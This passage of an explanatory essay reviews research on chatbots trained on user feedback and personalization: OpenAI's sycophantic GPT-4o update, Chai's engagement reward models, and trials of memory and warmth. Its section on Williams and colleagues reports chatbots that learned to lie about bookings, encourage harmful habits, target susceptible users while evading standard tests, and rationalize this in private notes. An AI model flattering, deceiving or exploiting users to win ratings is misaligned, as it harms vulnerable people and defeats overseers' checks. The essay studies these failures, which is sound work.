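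A platform could save time by starting from other people's tastes, as Gu and colleagues did. For each participant's personal model, they had to estimate only nine numbers, using 480 images. A heavy viewer gives an app about that many reactions in a day, so a platform might be able to build a similar model in a few days, even from noisier signals. But such a model can describe the viewer only as a mixture of people already in the system's data, and in Gu's experiment, personalizing images this way added little compared with images made for everyone.

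## Chatbots trained on their users' reactions

A chatbot company can learn what people like from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to every reply, without measuring heart rates or viewing times. In April 2025 OpenAI gave these ratings more weight in training GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated chatbot flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

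Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines AI sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, often by being overly flattering or agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated GPT-4o also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains each update in two stages. The model first learns to imitate good replies written by people or other models. It then writes its own replies to many prompts. Several weighted reward signals score these replies on things like correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and made other changes, including changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but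 OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can reverse which reply scores higher. Suppose an honest reply to someone's business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, 0.78 to 0.72. If it has 70%, the flattering reply does, 0.76 to 0.74.

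The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. People can press thumbs-up seconds after reading a reply about a business plan, long before they find out whether the plan was any good.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked fine, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied largely on users' approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to produce.

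The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI described the update as a change to the model's default personality. Many people's reactions had shaped one model for all of them. Its flattery still seemed personal because it praised each user's own plan or took their side in a quarrel. In the first section's terms, being agreed with has a lot of shared appeal, and the conversation supplies the details. The update was therefore more like a new snack recipe than a message written for one reader, even though users read different words.

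### Chai's chatbots and the users who came back

Chai Research had trained chatbots for engagement more directly two years earlier. People use its app to chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company used its logs to choose what these characters said.

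They first labelled millions of past replies by what the user did next. In the simplest scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. They then trained a small reward model to predict this label from the recent conversation. They left the chatbot itself unchanged, but had it draft four replies to each message and used the reward model to pick one, as in the later persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

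When trained on 12 million labelled replies, the reward model made conversations 51% longer than without it. Choosing from eight drafts instead of four added about 7%, and choosing from 16 added about 14%. The first section's formula also predicts roughly equal gains from each doubling, since the expected best of 4, 8 and 16 draws is 1.03, 1.42 and 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. But generating more drafts takes more computation, and a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, so Irvine and colleagues kept to four.

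They then followed new users for 30 days to compare three reward models with no reward model. The second model predicted whether the user would press a button asking for a different reply.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
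| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would have been active on day 30 anyway, an increase of 30.3% would bring that to 13%.

Of the three systems, the one that produced the longest conversations brought back the fewest users. Ending a reply with a question may prolong a conversation without making the user more likely to return the next month. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the second and third systems may have retained users equally well. According to the abstract, conversations up to 70% longer translated into more than 30% better retention, but conversations were only 16.8% longer in the test that produced the retention figure.

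Chai also asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to predict a four-star rating had no clear effect on conversation length, but one trained to predict at least three stars made conversations about 10% longer. Avoiding bad replies apparently worked better than seeking the highest-rated ones. OpenAI likewise considers a thumbs-down useful, because it usually means something went wrong.

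The reward models learned from all users' conversations and received no profile of the individual user, although the recent messages would often reveal something about her. Chai's gains therefore come from pooled feedback, and the tests don't measure what learning from each person separately would add. Users also kept the same system for all 30 days, so their return visits show engagement but don't show that their preferences changed.

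### Learning to exploit two users in a hundred

A model trained on pooled feedback can still learn to treat people differently. In the clearest demonstration, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on the reactions of simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

A language model played most of the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The chatbot being trained was usually Llama 3 8B, a small open model that had already had safety training. After each round of conversations, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to write more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

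The experiments covered four situations: therapy-like chats, booking a ticket, advice on whether to try something risky, and political questions. In the first experiments, all the simulated users gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour, and the chatbot learned to behave badly within a few rounds. For example, the booking system always failed, but users couldn't see this and gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking, or to talk people out of wanting the ticket. In the therapy chats, it told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that selling medicine from her workplace would be a kind of loan.

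Most real people probably wouldn't reward advice like that, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. Users in one group, whose background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful habits. Users in the other group, described as independent, preferred sound advice. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while still giving everyone else sound advice.

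A hypothetical example shows how this can raise average ratings. Suppose sound advice gets 8 out of 10 from most users and 4 from the susceptible 2%, while encouragement gets 3 from most users and 9 from the susceptible. Giving everyone sound advice averages 7.92, and giving everyone encouragement averages 3.12. Giving encouragement only to the susceptible, and sound advice to everyone else, averages 8.02. A broadcaster has to give everyone the same advice, so it would choose sound advice. A chatbot can give each group the advice it rates higher, which improves the average by only about 1% but gives the susceptible users harmful advice every time.

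This differs in kind from showing everyone the same thing. Advertisers can also target gullible people, but they have to decide to do so and work out who those people are. Here the researchers trained the chatbot only to get higher ratings, and it learned to identify gullible users and how to exploit them.

The notes about gullibility made susceptible users easy to recognize, but the chatbot could also target them without those notes. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were susceptible. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in people who liked red and not in people who liked blue. When both groups had identical notes and opening messages, it could only tell them apart by how they responded during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations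 with the others. Less distinctive cues made the targeting less accurate, so some of the harm reached users who didn't reward it.

### Why the usual checks miss it

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after training, and none at all when only 2% of users were susceptible, probably because the test questions don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Reading real conversations could reveal the behaviour even when it is rare. If 2% of users were susceptible, a random sample of 100 users would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. But usually only the company that runs the chatbot can draw such a sample, and a reviewer would still have to recognize the advice as harmful.

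*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) had identified this lack of human review as one reason chatbots pose a new kind of risk. Another was that long conversations let a chatbot persuade someone in steps too small to notice.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning may not help much either. Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot write private notes before it answered, and in them it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

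To reduce the harmful behaviour, the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This had little effect on the behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round. This often helped, but in the booking task it led the chatbot to stop lying about bookings and discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

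### What the simulation leaves open

Williams and colleagues decided in advance that some users would reward harmful advice, so the experiment can't show how many real people do. It also gave every conversation a rating, but real users choose whether to rate one, and the people who enjoy flattery most may do so more or less often than others. The researchers acknowledge that some of the situations were also unrealistic. The booking system never worked, and users who took the risky action always had a good experience.

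They found similar behaviour in three sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, so the result doesn't depend on one small model. As evidence from real people, they cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their evaluators on factual and programming questions. Those evaluators were not ordinary users, and a model with no information about its evaluators can only learn tricks that work on most of them. The study therefore supports the general mechanism but doesn't test whether models learn to target particular users.

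The simulated users' preferences didn't change, so Williams and colleagues called the behavior "feedback gaming" and reserved "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as a change in what the user values. Their chatbot identified people who already wanted encouragement and gave it to them. The recommenders described earlier instead raised their scores by changing simulated users' tastes. Williams and colleagues also trained the chatbot over conversations of up to ten turns, where slow manipulation might succeed, but this didn't make it much more harmful. They attribute that to unstable training, so a better method might give a different result.

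### What flattering advice does to people's quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with real people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first checked how common flattery is and found that eleven AI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one test, the models judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

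In the most realistic experiment, 800 people talked to a version of GPT-4o for eight turns about a quarrel from their own lives. For half of them, the researchers told the model to treat the person's actions as justified. These people were afterwards more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behaviour, by about half a point.

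Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in the preprint that people also rated the flattering model's replies 9% higher for quality, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Training on such ratings would make a model more flattering, which fits what happened to GPT-4o.

However, the other half of the participants talked to a model that the researchers had told to treat their actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, rather than to a neutral model. The results therefore measure the difference between the effects of approval and disapproval, and some of that difference may come from people disliking criticism or from criticism making them more willing to apologize. Comparisons between matched and mismatched political messages had the same weakness. The approving model was at least realistic, because it endorsed people's actions about as often as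 leading commercial models do.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. The effects on feeling right and on willingness to make amends were larger, perhaps because people have less settled views about a stranger's quarrel than about their own. Neither the reply's tone (warm or machine-like) nor its stated source (a person or an AI) made a detectable difference to these judgments. Labels on advertisements, by contrast, were associated with far fewer clicks.

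Knowing that chatbots flatter may not protect people. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, told Stanford University (2026) that users are aware of it. Yet participants who had talked to the flattering model were about as likely to call their model objective or fair as those who had talked to the critical one. This may be because people notice praise more easily than omissions. The flattering model mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often and considered that person's point of view less.

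The flattering model did this without a profile of any user. It had the same instruction for everyone and otherwise relied on what each person wrote. The preprint also reports that no measured trait, such as age, personality or use of AI, significantly changed how much the flattery raised people's ratings of the model or their wish to return to it. If that is right, the appeal of flattery is mostly shared across people, and a company could achieve most of it without knowing anything about its users in advance.

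Cheng and colleagues asked their questions right after the chat and didn't check whether anyone later apologized or used the model again. As in the flood-budget experiment, people's beliefs may have changed while their desires, such as wanting to keep a friendship, stayed the same.

### Memory, profiles and a reward for each person

Many chatbots can now remember facts about a user from earlier conversations. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The April update also changed memory, so it's impossible to tell from the episode how much memory contributed and how much the thumbs signal did.

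A profile could increase flattery by giving the model information about what the user wants to hear, but people often reveal this themselves, as in the persuasion experiments. In Williams and colleagues' political questions, the chatbot could infer the user's opinion from the wording and learned to agree strongly with it. A profile should matter more when someone asks a neutral question, such as whether a new tax is a good idea. To measure the effect, a researcher could ask a model the same neutral questions with the user's own profile, with a stranger's profile and with none. Including the stranger's profile would test whether any long description of a person makes the model more agreeable, or only an accurate one.

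A bigger step would be to train on each person's reactions separately. Gârbacea (2026) argues for this in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, on the grounds that an averaged reward suits hardly anyone. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, a model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. She reports that personalized models do 15–30% better than others on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text.

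The same arithmetic applies to flattery. If 60% of users reward agreement and 40% reward candour, separate rewards would give the second group the honest replies it wants, but that group's ratings would no longer restrain flattery in replies to everyone else. People who reward encouragement of a harmful habit would no longer be a small part of an average. Their own ratings would steer the model's replies to them, so it wouldn't need a cue to identify them. Williams and colleagues expect that a separate model for each user would make the problem worse. The shortage of data from any one person would slow this down.

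Gârbacea recognizes the risk of manipulation and proposes "bounded personalization", in which the model adapts to the individual but safety rules stay the same for everyone. This is easy to apply to the length of an answer or the amount of jargon. Agreement is harder to classify, because the same learned preference may lead a model to encourage a nervous student before an exam, which is good manners, and a gambler before a trip to the casino, which is dangerous.

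In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. In May 2025 it said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

The new tests would probably have caught the April update, which flattered people in general. They would be less likely to catch a model that exploits only a few users, unless the test conversations include people like them. The early volunteers may not include such people either. Letting users choose a personality is safer than learning from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because a user can ask for blunt advice on a calm day and still get it on a day when she would have rewarded flattery.

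## Trials of personalized chatbots over days and weeks

Nearly all chatbot experiments so far have measured the chatbot's effect on people right after one conversation. A few recent trials brought the same people back over days or weeks, and two of them randomly assigned whether the chatbot had any information about the person. These two come closest to testing whether personalization changes what people want.

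### Five days of advice about relationships

In September 2026 Google DeepMind published *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial designed mainly to test personalization. Participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The chatbot introduced a topic each day, such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. The analysis covers the 992 people who finished all five sessions.

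Participants first filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, values, work, hobbies and recent life events. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups. In the control group, the chatbot had no information about the person and started afresh each day. In the memory group, it received a summary of the person's earlier sessions. In the survey group, it received a summary of the questionnaire from the first day. On a seven-point scale, the memory group rated the chatbot 0.8 points more personalized than the control group did, and the survey group rated it 0.9 points more.

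To measure closeness, the researchers had people pick one of seven pictures of two circles, representing themselves and the AI, that overlapped to different degrees. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. Average closeness over the five days was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey. The rise over time was about ten times the largest difference between groups. People also found the chatbot more competent and useful each day, and their conversations more intimate. Personalization had no detectable effect on any of these trends.

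Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure drove these changes more than personalization did. However, they randomized personalization but not exposure. All three groups talked to a chatbot every day, so "exposure" here means everything that changed between the first day and the fifth, including the topics and people's familiarity with the questions.

The trial also doesn't rule out an effect of memory. Closeness grew by 0.03 points more per session with memory than without it, with a standard error of 0.03. A difference of 0.09 points would fit the data too, and would mean that closeness grew 60% faster with memory than in the control group.

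### Where the personalized groups differed

After the first session, people in both personalized groups were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 points out of seven with memory and 0.39 with the survey. About half of the survey group's gap had closed by the fifth day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may seem intrusive if it knows things about people before they have got used to it. But on the first day the memory group's chatbot had no memories to use. It had only instructions on how to personalize, which the control chatbot lacked, and the researchers acknowledge that these may explain the gap. The instructions told the chatbot to give very few generic replies, which may have made its advice worse. GPT-4's political arguments also seemed to get worse when researchers asked it to write for a particular type of reader.

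The researchers also had a language model count the opinions, feelings, experiences and facts that people disclosed. The count rose faster in the memory group than in the control group. It was also about 10% higher on average, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People in the memory group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. When a chatbot mentions yesterday's quarrel, people are likely to give an update, so they may have shared more without becoming more willing to confide.

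To test reliance, the researchers asked people on the last day to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip and offered ten cents for each physically possible use. An AI assistant provided 20 suggestions, half of them impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. Neither personalized group accepted significantly more of the impossible suggestions. The memory group accepted about 0.5 more of the possible ones on average, but accepting good suggestions is sensible, and this was one of many exploratory comparisons.

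Before and after the trial, people rated how comfortable they would be asking different advisers about personal issues. Personalization made no detectable difference to their comfort with the chatbot. After the trial, with adjustment for earlier answers, people in the control group were less comfortable asking friends than asking the chatbot, by 0.62 points out of seven, and less comfortable asking experts, by 0.66 points. Akbulut and colleagues describe this as a decline in comfort with human advisers. But these figures measure comfort with human advisers relative to the chatbot, so greater comfort with the chatbot would produce the same result. People had also rated AI chatbots in general before the trial, whereas afterward they rated the one they had just used for five days.

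The survey group kept about 0.3 points more of its comfort with experts than the control group did. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so replaces a human adviser less easily, but they did not test this. People in all three groups also became more accepting of advice, care and friendship from AI, though acceptance of advice rose less in both personalized groups than in the control group.

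### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer and varied the chatbot's warmth as well as its memory. In their main trial, 1,996 British adults talked to a version of the open model Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

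The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity while it wrote. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one written to build a relationship with the user, for example by joking or claiming to have feelings, and the other written formally. The trial used five multiples of the vector, from −1, which made the chatbot colder, to +1, which made it warmer. The researchers also randomly assigned people to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations.

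| Outcome (scales of 0 to 100) | Difference between warm and cold chatbots |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by and connected to the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

Liking, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at moderate warmth, around +0.5, and were lower at +1. Unlike Tinbergen's chicks, people seem to have found the most extreme version off-putting. By the researchers' measure, the median chatbot released in 2025 had a warmth of 0.28, not far below the peak.

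The appeal of warmth also faded. In the first session, people rated warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was four points. Sadness at the end of each week increased, and it increased faster with warm chatbots. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting no longer matching liking, as can happen in addiction. In 23% of participants, liking fell over the month while sadness rose. The researchers estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one.

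That interpretation may be too strong. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may partly reflect ordinary sadness at saying goodbye. The classification also depends on the direction of each person's trends, however slight.

Everyone assigned a given strength of warmth got the same steering vector, so the warmth was not tailored to individuals. The memory was tailored, but it had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health. People did notice the memory, averaging 84 out of 100 with it and 33 without it when asked whether the AI remembered their earlier conversations. Memory moved people three points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend, about a fifth of the effect of warmth, and made AI in general seem 4.5 points more conscious. Even among people whose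 chatbot had no memory, warm chatbots seemed 13 points more personalized than cold ones, so some of the feeling of being known can come from a manner that is the same for every user.

### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, also tested an untailored chatbot. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times in three weeks, and it kept no memory of earlier conversations. People in both the flattering and neutral groups still felt more understood by their chatbot as the weeks passed. This supports the five-day trial's finding that people can grow closer to a chatbot that remembers nothing about them.

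People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of seven, while those with the neutral chatbot rated it 5.70. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome, so a second trial is needed to confirm the difference. The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, and the satisfaction question was in the weekly ones, so the difference could mean that flattery lowered satisfaction or that talking to a neutral chatbot raised it.

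Compared with the neutral version, flattery also narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to seek advice from their chatbot and from friends and family by 0.37 points out of seven. This effect did not detectably depend on how agreeable people were, how strong their social ties were or how much they had trusted AI advice beforehand. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that the appeal of flattery varied little with people's traits.

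### Training a model on one person's ratings

Google DeepMind's trial and the month-long trial personalized their chatbots by adding a description of the user to the model's instructions. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with training a model on the person's own ratings. The study brought back 530 people, from 52 countries, who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. In a session of about 52 minutes, each person talked to four models without knowing which was which.

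One model was an unmodified small version of Llama 3.1. The researchers trained a second on the pooled ratings of everyone in the original study. They trained a third on the same ratings, and it also learned a short numerical code for each person, which came before that person's messages in its input. The fourth had no extra training but received a description of the person based on their demographics and, for half of the participants, their past conversations and ratings.

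| Model | Share of people's first choices after one reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with the unmodified model (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a code for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The pooled model, which used the same ratings without tailoring to individuals, achieved three quarters of the improvement. Adding the personal code raised the rating by about 1.5 points, which was small but statistically significant, and did not significantly change which model people ranked first. The pooled model could still adapt to the subject of each conversation, so this gain reflects only the effect of tailoring to the individual.

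People liked a model less when it had a description of them than when it had no information about them. This may not apply to the best commercial chatbots, because Kirk and colleagues used fairly small models and did not refine the instructions. The models with descriptions also wrote shorter replies, which explains much of their disadvantage, since people liked longer ones. The two trained models wrote longer replies. Their replies also became more flattering and did more to encourage a relationship, a milder version of what happened when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' ratings.

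These results may partly explain why memory had so little effect in the month-long trial, which also gave a Llama model a written summary of the user. That method is similar to the least popular one here. Training on each person's ratings might have had more effect, but in a single session it did only slightly better than pooled training.

### How far the null results reach

For the five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues planned for about 380 people per group, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but got about 330. Their results are compatible with the survey lowering closeness by up to 0.2 points out of seven or raising it by up to 0.3. The month-long trial was more precise, with about 1,000 people in each memory condition. Its confidence intervals for warmth suggest that if memory had changed engagement by about 2.6 points out of 100, the trial would usually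 have detected it.

A precise estimate of the average effect can miss a large effect on a few people. Suppose memory raised the desire for AI companionship by 40 points in the most susceptible 2% of users and had no effect on the rest. The average would rise by 0.8 points, too little for the month-long trial to detect. The chatbots in Williams and colleagues' simulation exploited a minority of that size.

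Participants also spent little time with the chatbots, about 100 to 200 minutes in total in the month-long trial and 75 to 100 in the five-day trial. By comparison, users of the companion app Emochi reportedly average 150 minutes a day. A memory built from a few short conversations may also contain too little to make much difference, though the survey group's questionnaire gave the chatbot far more information from the start.

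All of these trials paid people to take part. The five-day trial paid $20 an hour plus a bonus for finishing, so someone bored by a chatbot with no memory of them still had a good reason to return. About nine in ten people completed it, with no significant difference between the groups. The trial therefore can't show whether personalization would bring unpaid users back. Its assigned topics also limited how the chatbot could use personal information. A companion app could start a conversation about a user's interest in sailing, but this chatbot had to start with the day's exercise on relationships.

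The most important limitation is that none of these chatbots was designed to hold each person's attention. Akbulut and colleagues instructed theirs to use personal details subtly and, after a pilot, to avoid escalating people's emotions. Neither memory trial tested different replies on a user and kept the kind that made her stay longer. In the first section's terms, these chatbots had personalization without search, because they had information about the user but no score showing which use of it worked. The null results are good evidence about ordinary memory features used for a few weeks, but weak evidence about a system trained on one person's reactions for months.

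### Perceptions of the AI and changes in what people want

Most of the measured changes are in how people perceived the chatbot, including how close, competent and likeable it seemed and whether they rated it as a friend or as conscious. Someone can come to see a chatbot as a friend without wanting to spend more time with it. People changed their behaviour by sharing more personal details, but only while talking to the chatbot. Their sadness at the end of a week was also about the particular chatbot they were about to lose.

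Comfort with human advisers and the intention to seek AI companionship are closer to preferences, because they concern choices people might make outside the trial. The only detectable effect of personalization on comfort with human advisers was that the survey group stayed more comfortable asking experts. One would expect the opposite if personalization drew people away from human advice.

The stronger evidence of a preference shift comes from warmth, which was the same for everyone at a given strength. After a month, people with warm chatbots intended more strongly to seek AI companionship than people with cold ones, after adjusting for their answers at the start. In a separate group who had only one session, warmth made no detectable difference to this intention a month later. The month-long users answered on their last day, so it is unknown whether their intention lasted or whether they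 acted on it. Satisfaction with social contact is harder to classify, because people in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial judged their time with others differently but did not choose less of it.

*PRISM-X* provides some evidence about preferences over two years, from returning participants who had each written a few sentences in 2023 about how they wanted AI to behave. By 2025 the share who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%, yet 92% agreed that their old statement still reflected what they wanted. Seeing their own words may have encouraged them to agree, although 47% made edits, mostly small ones. Kirk and colleagues sorted the statements into themes and found that only one had become significantly more common, a wish for personalized guidance, which rose from 42% to 50%. Using AI may have made people want more personalization, but there was no comparison group that avoided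 AI, so the increase could equally come from hearing more about personalized features.
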